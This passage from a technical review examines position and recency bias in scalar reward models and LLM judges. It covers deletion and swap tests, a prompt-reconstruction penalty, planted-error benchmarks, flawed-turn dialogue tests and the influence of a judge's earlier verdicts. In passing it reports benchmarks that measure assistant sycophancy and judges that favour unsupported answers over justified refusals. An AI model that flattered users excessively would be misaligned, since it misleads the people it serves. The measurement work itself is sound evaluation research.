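This makes deletion a poor test of whether a model can use early turns. Suppose reply A in the peanut case began, "Since you can't have peanuts". With turn 1 deleted, a reward model could still give A credit for taking account of an allergy, even though the earlier turns no longer showed one, and the score gap would barely change. If turn 1 instead mentioned an allergy to sunflower seeds, it would contradict A's opening and make A's suggestion dangerous, so the same model might score A far lower. Deletion is more informative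 when the reply doesn't repeat the remark, as in the original example.

The swapped questions also help to interpret the QRM-Llama3-8B result. When the Llama reward models were given another problem's question, they did slightly worse than no selection, so their preferences among solutions had become useless. The gaps in Mao and colleagues' test survived a similar swap. The way the candidates differ can explain both results. Solutions to the same maths problem look alike and differ mainly in whether they are right, and none of them is right for another problem. Chat replies often also differ in detail, tone or accuracy, and those differences remain after a swap.

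### Deleting early or late steps

The rows for deleted steps bear more directly on position because they compare the beginning of a text with its end. Removing the second half of the solution lowered the Skywork models' results more than removing the first. The 7B model lost 2.9 points without the second half and 1.0 without the first, which at first looks like a recency bias.

But the second half of a solution includes the final answer, and even a perfect reward model would choose badly without it. Late steps also often repeat earlier results, so deleting the first half removes less information than its length suggests. The Llama outcome model showed no such pattern, losing 3.0 points without the first half and 2.6 without the second.

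When Xu and colleagues deleted every step and left only the boxed answer, the scores changed more than under any other deletion. For the smaller Skywork model, deleting the first half of the steps also changed the ranking of solutions much more than deleting the question did. These models do use text from well before the end, at least within a single solution, which is evidence against the last few tokens fixing the score.

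Small differences in the table deserve little weight. On one of the four tests, MATH500, deleting the question raised the smaller Skywork model's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0%. On another, Minerva Math, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 39.3% to 41.9%. Deleting the question is unlikely to have helped either model judge the solutions, so chance probably moves individual results by a point or two.

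### Recovering the prompt from the reply

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make a reward model depend more on the prompt. They reason that we can usually guess the question from a good answer. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's vector from the reply's vector, and penalise replies that give a poor reconstruction.

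The decoder's input is a list of features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the reply. From these, it predicts a vector that represents the prompt, which Lu and colleagues take from the last token of the prompt in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The squared error of the prediction is

$$s(h,y) = \lVert D(y) - \mathbf{x}_h \rVert^2$$

where *D*(*y*) is the decoder's prediction from reply *y* and **x**<sub>h</sub> is the prompt's actual vector. A low error means that the reply fits the prompt.

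The decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts, each with four replies that differ in length and tone, so it learns to rely on what the replies share. In a test on 300 replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer or more flattering, the original had a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. Training on the same total number of replies, but with 80,000 prompts and one reply each, gave 83.3%.

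The decoder distinguished the replies people chose from those they rejected with 48.7% accuracy, no better than chance. Fitting the prompt's topic is evidently not the same as being a good reply. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the error adds information that the preference labels don't contain.

If A is the better reply, the reward model's loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{gap} + k\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

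where *k* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that people choose A 73% of the time, so that ordinary training would aim for a gap of 1. If *ks* is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the sum inside the brackets reaches 1 only when the gap is 2. With the errors the other way round, the best gap is 0. The reward model ends up learning the ordinary reward minus *ks*.

On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, above RRM's 85.9%. For the 2B version, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. The 9B model got slightly worse at ordinary chat and at safety. The decoder can rate a refusal of a harmful request as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues turn the correction off when the chosen reply fits much worse than the rejected one.

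The most relevant test compared two long rewrites of the same helpful reply, one on topic and the other drifting slightly from the user's request. The standard 9B reward model chose the on-topic rewrite 50.0% of the time, which is chance level, and 64.2% of the time with the correction. This suggests that a reward model can neglect even the user's current request, so when one fails to use turn 1, distance may not be the cause.

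The method probably wouldn't solve the peanut case. The user's request for a snack is equally easy to guess from either reply. Reply B also mentions peanuts, as the conversation does, so it could even have the lower error. Lu and colleagues warn that their score may reward replies that are on topic but wrong. They also caution that they trained and tested mainly on single-turn data, which leaves out dependencies between turns.

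### When the supplied context decides

ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark from 2025, has 2,000 pairs of replies in which the better reply depends on documents supplied with the question. Some pairs compare an answer with a refusal, and the refusal is better only when the documents don't support an answer.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, ran many models on a test split of about 400 pairs. Skywork-Reward-8B has a scalar reward head. They scored the other models below by the total log-probability of each reply, so those results describe language models used as reward models. Accuracy in per cent was:

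| Model | Documents contain the answer | Documents don't contain it | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70.0 | 2.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.6 | 28.0 | 59.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 74.4 | 30.0 | 56.8 |
| Ministral-8B after contextual training | 93.0 | 78.0 | 72.7 |

A model that always favoured answering would get 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Skywork-Reward-8B came close to 0% in the second, so it almost never scored a justified refusal above an unsupported answer. Each category has only about fifty pairs, but chance can't explain a result that low.

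The last row shows a more promising result. Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B with DPO on 1,600 pairs from the benchmark's training split and 940 legal pairs. Accuracy rose in both columns, which a stronger general preference for answers or for refusals couldn't have caused. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone raised overall accuracy only to 60.3%, so the contrast between better and worse replies mattered.

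The change is easier to see in a test on American housing law, where the model is given the relevant statute and compares a "yes" conclusion with a "no" conclusion. Before training, Ministral-8B was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no, so the statute made almost no difference. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2% respectively. It no longer chose "yes" almost every time, but it still made many mistakes.

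Differences in reply length can skew results from pairs like these. In Franzone and colleagues' own legal benchmark, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100, so a preference for short replies would look like caution. They rewrote replies to make the lengths more similar, and accuracy after training on the combined data rose from 66.0% to 84.9%. They rewrote the test pairs in the same way, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Anyone who builds pairs around an early remark would also need to make the reply lengths similar.

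### From whole prompts to single turns

A reward model with a strong last-turn bias could pass a test that swaps the whole history, because the swap also replaces the latest request, and that alone would change the model's reward gap.

To test early turns, researchers could keep the latest message fixed and apply Mao and colleagues' split to the earlier part of the history. Write *e* for the early turns and *u* for the latest user message. For each pair of replies, the offset *d*(*u*) would satisfy

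$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\sigma\big(g(e,u) - d(u)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and *g*(*e*, *u*) − *d*(*u*) would be the part of the gap that depends on the early turns. Here are invented gaps between replies A and B for two reward models:

| Remark in turn 1 | Gap in model 1 | Early-turn part | Gap in model 2 | Early-turn part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Peanut allergy | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No allergy | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
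| Sunflower-seed allergy | 1.0 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The offsets are 1.1 and 0. If a tax question replaced the whole conversation, both gaps might fall to 0, and both models would seem to use the prompt, although only the second uses turn 1. The choice of early turns also matters, because randomly chosen turns would rarely mention an allergy and would hide the difference between the two models.

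A few experiments have edited parts of a dialogue. Fan and colleagues replaced single utterances with filler, but they measured how well Llama 2 predicted the next reply, not how a reward model scored it. Dou and colleagues used a reward model, but they edited only two conversations by hand, and their larger test on HH-RLHF deleted the history from the front instead of turn by turn. Li and colleagues changed the instruction behind every simulated assistant turn to create training data. Changing it at just one turn, and varying which turn, would test where in a conversation a mistake affects the score.

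## Errors and evidence placed early, in the middle or late

Researchers can test for position bias by planting the same kind of flaw in different places and checking where a model misses it. In the trail-mix example, the flaw is in an early turn, and the model has to account for it at the end of the conversation. In the peanut case, the flaw is always in the last reply, and the evidence against it comes early. A model could handle one of these well and the other badly, so results from one kind of experiment may not apply to the other.

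### Planting errors in long replies

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a small piece of text (the needle) in a much longer one. Their needles were errors placed at different points in a long reply to one prompt. The test therefore varies position within a single reply, not across the turns of a conversation, but it is closer to the trail-mix example than to the peanut case.

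Huang and colleagues took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 answer each one at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each answer, then inserted a flawed passage in one and a similar but sound passage at the same place in the other. For example, a long hiking guide might state in one copy that water boils at 120°C at sea level, and in the other that it boils at 100°C. They had GPT-4o write the factual passages to suit the surrounding text, and used a fixed set of harmful phrases for the safety errors. Since the rest of the text is identical, a general preference for longer or better-written replies can't determine which copy scores higher.

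There was one insertion point per 1,000 tokens, which makes 36 combinations of length and position across the eight lengths. With 100 prompts and two types of error, that gives 7,200 pairs, the total that Huang and colleagues report. Each combination would then have only 100 pairs per type of error. If the true accuracy were 80%, chance could easily move a measured value by 8 points in either direction, so the broad trends are more reliable than any single value.

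Huang and colleagues tested one scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one LLM judge, GPT-4o. The scalar model caught errors more often when they were towards the end of the reply, and its accuracy depended less on length than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was most accurate on replies of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy generally fell as replies grew longer. It did better with errors at the beginning or end than in the middle, as in the lost-in-the-middle experiments. The paper shows the accuracies as heat maps and describes the trends in words, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

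The scalar model's result fits the definition of recency bias, at least within a reply, because a false statement about boiling water is equally false wherever it appears in a guide.

### Why late errors may be easier to catch

Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model's preference comes from its training pairs. Both replies in a pair follow the same prompt, so the two inputs differ only in their later part, and the model may learn to focus its attention there. This agrees with what a reward model should learn from shared histories. But it explains a preference for the reply over the prompt better than it explains a preference for the end of the reply over its beginning. In the needle test, the reply probably makes up most of the input, so nearly every error falls in the part where training pairs differ.

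The explanation might still work if the replies in training were short. All the differences between them would then have been within a few hundred tokens of the end, and the model could have learned to rely on text at that distance. But accuracy should then fall as replies get longer. Suppose a model detects 90% of errors in the last 1,000 tokens and 70% of earlier ones. If errors were spread evenly, its accuracy would be 90% on 1,000-token replies, 80% on 2,000-token replies and 72.5% on 8,000-token replies. The scalar model's accuracy is relatively steady across lengths, which fits a preference for the last part of a reply, however long that part is, better than one for a fixed number of tokens.

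The causal mask may also explain the late advantage for factual errors. When the model reaches a false statement near the end, it has already processed thousands of tokens that might contradict it, whereas a false statement near the beginning has little text before it. The model can still register a conflict with an early error at later positions, but only while processing text that is itself correct. Detecting harmful phrases doesn't require this comparison, so an equally large late advantage for them would count against this explanation.

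The final-token readout may also contribute. The two copies have the same text after the inserted passage, so their final vectors can differ only if attention carries information about the error forward. For an early error in the longest replies, that distance is more than 7,000 tokens.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues built 30,000 preference pairs, split them into four groups by reply length, and trained scalar and generative reward models on each group. The scalar models' accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed with the length of the training replies, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer ones. This experiment measured overall accuracy, so longer training replies could still have changed where in a reply the scalar models caught errors.

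Late errors may outweigh early ones even more across turns than within a single reply. The replies in a training pair differ from the first sentence onwards, so a model has some reason to learn from errors at the start of a reply. But in the usual pairs, both replies follow the same conversation history, so the pairs never contain a better and a worse version of the assistant's earlier turns.

### Comparing scalar reward models with LLM judges

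GPT-4o has no reward head, but its accuracy also depended on where the error was, so reading one number from the final token can't be the only cause of position effects. GPT-4o was more accurate when the error came at the beginning, while the scalar model showed no comparable advantage. Reading the score from the final token could explain that difference, but so could preference training, model size or the underlying language model.

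An LLM judge also produces each word from the vector at the last position, but it does this many times. If it writes an analysis before its verdict, it can describe an early error there, so that the description is close to the verdict. A scalar reward model has to extract everything it needs for its score in a single pass.

A fairer comparison would start from one language model, train it both ways on the same pairs and give both versions the needle test. The models from the training-length experiment would be good candidates.

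On the main part of their benchmark, which doesn't control where flaws occur, Huang and colleagues found that small scalar models often matched much larger judges. For chat, writing and two question-answering tasks, a model had to identify the best of four replies. For maths reasoning, it had to pick the better of two. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Method | Overall | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
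|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | Scalar score | 74.9 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | Scalar score | 68.2 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Picks the best reply | 74.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Scores each reply | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | Picks the best reply | 60.9 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | Scores each reply | 41.1 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 64.0 |

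When GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored replies one at a time, as a scalar model does, they lost about 20 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to ties, which they count as errors, because judges often give similar replies the same score. Ties could have affected the needle test too. If GPT-4o scored the two copies separately, one bad sentence in 8,000 tokens might not have changed the score, even if GPT-4o had detected the error.

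LLM judges had an advantage on the reasoning task, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2% and most scalar models scored around 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the judges' ability to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the preference labels for the other four tasks, so those scores measure agreement with two LLM judges, not with people.

### Connecting a reply to a long context

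In the peanut case, a model must connect the reply to a much earlier passage. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studied this ability in LLM judges, including some trained specifically for judging. The judges compared answers to questions about contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, mostly documents.

To see whether judges used the critical passages, Tang and colleagues measured attention and influence. For attention, they calculated what share of a passage's tokens ranked among the *k* most-attended tokens when the model produced its answer. If a passage has 20 tokens and 3 of them make the list, the share is 15%. For influence, they multiplied each attention weight *A* by the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, and added the results over the attention heads:

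$$\text{influence} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \left| A \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} \right|$$

The loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer. Some informative tokens strongly influenced the output but received little attention, while less meaningful text received more. Tang and colleagues conclude that poorly directed attention leads to wrong answers, and that existing reward models fail to connect replies with the critical parts of the context.

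These measures support a weaker conclusion. A small attention weight can still have a large effect, as in the earlier comparison of a start marker with the word "allergy", so the model does use a passage that has low attention and high influence. The formula also ignores the sign of the slope, so it can't show whether the passage made the correct answer more or less likely.

Accuracy at different context lengths is more direct evidence. In a preliminary test of two tasks, the judges did well on contexts under 1,000 tokens, and the best came close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges in the main comparison fell below 50%. The full benchmark has more tasks, and there most judges were above 50% at that length. Some of its results for choosing the better of two replies, in per cent, were:

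| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after long-context training | 65.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after long-context training | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

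Losing track of the evidence can't by itself explain a score of 0.8%, because random guessing would be right about half the time. Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to give a verdict in the required format when the input was long. The inputs to Con-J-Qwen2-7B were also far longer than its normal limit of 32,000 tokens. Some of the improvement after training must therefore come from learning to give verdicts in the required format, rather than from connecting replies with distant passages.

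The mix of tasks also changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, questions about a single document make up 119 of the 265 items at 128,000 tokens but only 17 of the 445 at 4,000. This may be why Qwen2.5-72B did best on the longest inputs. These figures show how well judges perform at different lengths and on different tasks, but not whether they use early passages less than late ones.

To create training data, Tang and colleagues find the critical passages in a long context and show a strong model only those passages, which makes its verdict more reliable. They then put the irrelevant text back to restore the full length. This method could help test whether a reward model's accuracy depends on where the evidence appears. Because the verdict is settled before the irrelevant text is put back, researchers could place the critical passages at the beginning, middle or end of that text and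 compare the results.

Tang and colleagues also trained two scalar reward models on their data, but these improved by only about 2 points. They say the gain was small because the models were already accurate and the amount of training data was modest. Scalar models have an advantage in this kind of test because they always return a number, so they can't fail by giving an answer in the wrong format.

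### Conversations with one flawed turn

Tests on documents don't show whether a judge can find a flaw in the middle of a dialogue. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates pairs of conversations to test this. In each pair, one conversation has a flaw in exactly one assistant turn and the other has no flaws.

Both conversations draw on the same reference document, which can be a computer science paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. The program chooses one of seven flaws, such as contradicting an earlier answer, inventing an answer or forgetting an instruction. It also chooses how the user behaves, such as being sceptical or vague. GPT-5.5 then plans each conversation turn by turn and writes it. The flawed turn has to match the others in tone and length.

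The better conversation includes a similar challenge, but the assistant handles it well. If the flaw is an invented answer, for instance, the user in both conversations asks something that the document doesn't cover, and the assistant in the better one admits that it doesn't know. Without the matching challenge, a judge could spot the worse conversation from the user's questions alone.

GPT-5.5 also checks that the plans make sense, that the flaw appears only in the intended turn, and that the document supports everything else the assistant claims. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed these checks. Tang and colleagues then removed pairs on which all judges got the same result, pairs that human reviewers had found faulty, and the hardest 5% of the rest, leaving 652 pairs.

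A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, identifies the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. Requiring the turn is useful for studying position, because a judge that picks the right conversation but identifies the wrong turn hasn't found the flaw. Requiring the type makes the test harder, but dropping that requirement hardly changed the ranking of the 21 judges (rank correlation 0.968).

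Tang and colleagues break their main results down by judge, subject and type of flaw, but not by the position of the flawed turn. A breakdown by turn would also be hard to interpret. Some flaws, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction, can't occur in the assistant's first turn. GPT-5.5 also chooses which turn to spoil and may tend to put certain flaws in certain turns.

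The type of flaw makes a large difference to a judge's accuracy. Tang and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model to rate judges and conversation pairs on one scale. They rate Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,510 and a typical pair in which the assistant should have asked for clarification at 1,525, which gives Opus 4.7 a 48% chance of full credit. They rate a typical pair with an invented answer at 849, which raises the chance to 98%. If one of these flaws tended to come earlier in conversations than the other, accuracy by turn could show a strong position effect even if the judge had no position bias.

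In a follow-up with 100 pairs, the judges rated each conversation separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to what a scalar reward model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, while for the three weakest judges the difference was less than 1 point. One flawed turn can therefore greatly lower a strong judge's score. However, the prompt asked the judges to look for a flaw and identify the worst turn, and a scalar reward model gets no such instruction.

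### Following a flaw from turn to turn

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests the effect of turn position more directly. It uses audio-language models as safety judges of spoken dialogues with 3 to 10 turns, and compares their sensitivity and specificity at each later turn with those at the first. The differences between turns were large enough to matter in practice and depended on the input modality. This is evidence that turn position affects models without a scalar readout, though speech may create difficulties that text doesn't.

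In ordinary dialogues, a judge's bias is harder to tell from a real difference between turns. *FIGS* (2026) has an LLM judge rate whole conversations, each with five user turns, for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and quote the sentence that shows the failure most clearly. Only 6% of the quoted failures were in the assistant's first reply, and between 57% and 63% were in the last two. An even spread would put 20% in the first reply and 40% in the last two.

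These figures look like the result of a recency bias in the judge, but the failures may really come late, because the user's pressure on the assistant builds up over the conversation. The same judge looked for replies that were cold or lectured the user after a personal disclosure, and it found 34% to 38% of those failures in the first reply. A judge that mostly ignored early turns would be unlikely to find so many there.

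Some flaws span several turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on conversations with an ordering agent for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed. It caught problems visible within one turn, such as invented statistics or a reply in the wrong language, but the more a problem depended on several turns, the more often the judge missed it, for example when the reviewer had to keep track of the customer's basket.

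This suggests that a judge can have trouble combining information from several turns even if it can find a flaw in any one of them. But this judge may have missed errors in the basket partly because its instructions covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation.

Human labels aren't always a reliable guide to which turn went wrong. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how chatbots support people in crisis, using clinicians to assess the replies. The clinicians' agreement was 0.64 when they graded the final turn against a set of criteria, but about 0.03 when they labelled the same conversations turn by turn (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers withdrew their analysis of how quality changed from turn to turn.

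In one test, a chatbot got credit for meeting a criterion in any turn, not just the last. This marked another 13.5% of criteria as met, and agreement between the automated scores and the clinicians fell from 0.810 to 0.612. The clinicians were told to grade the final turn, so the drop doesn't prove that scoring the final turn is better. If an evaluation is designed to score only the last turn, a judge that follows that rule isn't biased.

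Planted flaws avoid the need for turn-by-turn human labels, and the method of Huang and colleagues would adapt well to dialogue. Researchers could insert a harmful phrase in turn *k* of one copy of a conversation and a harmless phrase at the same place in the other. For a scalar reward model, the effect of the flaw would be

$$D_k = r(\text{harmless phrase in turn } k) - r(\text{harmful phrase in turn } k)$$

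If the phrase is equally harmful wherever it appears and nobody responds to it, *D<sub>k</sub>* should be about the same for every turn. A model with *D*₈ = 2.0 and *D*₂ = 0.2 would have a strong recency bias. Because the copies differ only in that phrase, a judge that sees both side by side could look for the difference, which is why the RankJudge program writes its two conversations separately. A scalar model can't do this because it scores each copy alone.

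A small *D*₂ could come from training on pairs with a shared history, even if the model had no difficulty attending to turn 2.

### How a judge's earlier verdicts affect later ones

An LLM judge can also respond too strongly to history unrelated to the dialogue it is judging. Temkit found this in *AMEL*, where 12 models reviewed code, forum comments and meals. Some of the histories were one-sided, meaning that 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same.

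After a history of mostly "no", the chance of another "no" rose by an average of 11 percentage points. A history of mostly "yes" raised the chance of "yes" by 5 points. A history split evenly between the two still made "no" 10 points more likely than in a fresh conversation. Effects were about twice as large on items where a model had been very uncertain as on items where it had always given the same answer.

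More history made little difference. Temkit tested 5, 10, 20 and 50 earlier turns, and going from 5 to 50 changed the average shift by only about 0.2 points. The effect may level off even sooner, since he didn't test fewer than five turns. It may also level off more slowly in some models. The probability that Llama 3.2 3B would begin its answer with "yes" rose another 13 points between 5 and 50 turns of mostly "yes" history.

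Most of the shift comes from the earlier verdicts rather than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly mixed verdicts with simple factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's shift towards "no" in code reviews fell from 30 points to 5, and Llama's fell from 45 to 18.

The history in these experiments records the judge's own work on other items. A judge could be swayed by that history and still miss the peanut allergy in turn 1 of the dialogue it is judging, so the two problems need separate tests. An experiment that moves a flaw from turn to turn should use a fresh session for each conversation. Otherwise, a run of flawed conversations could make the judge harsher towards the next one, wherever its flaw was.
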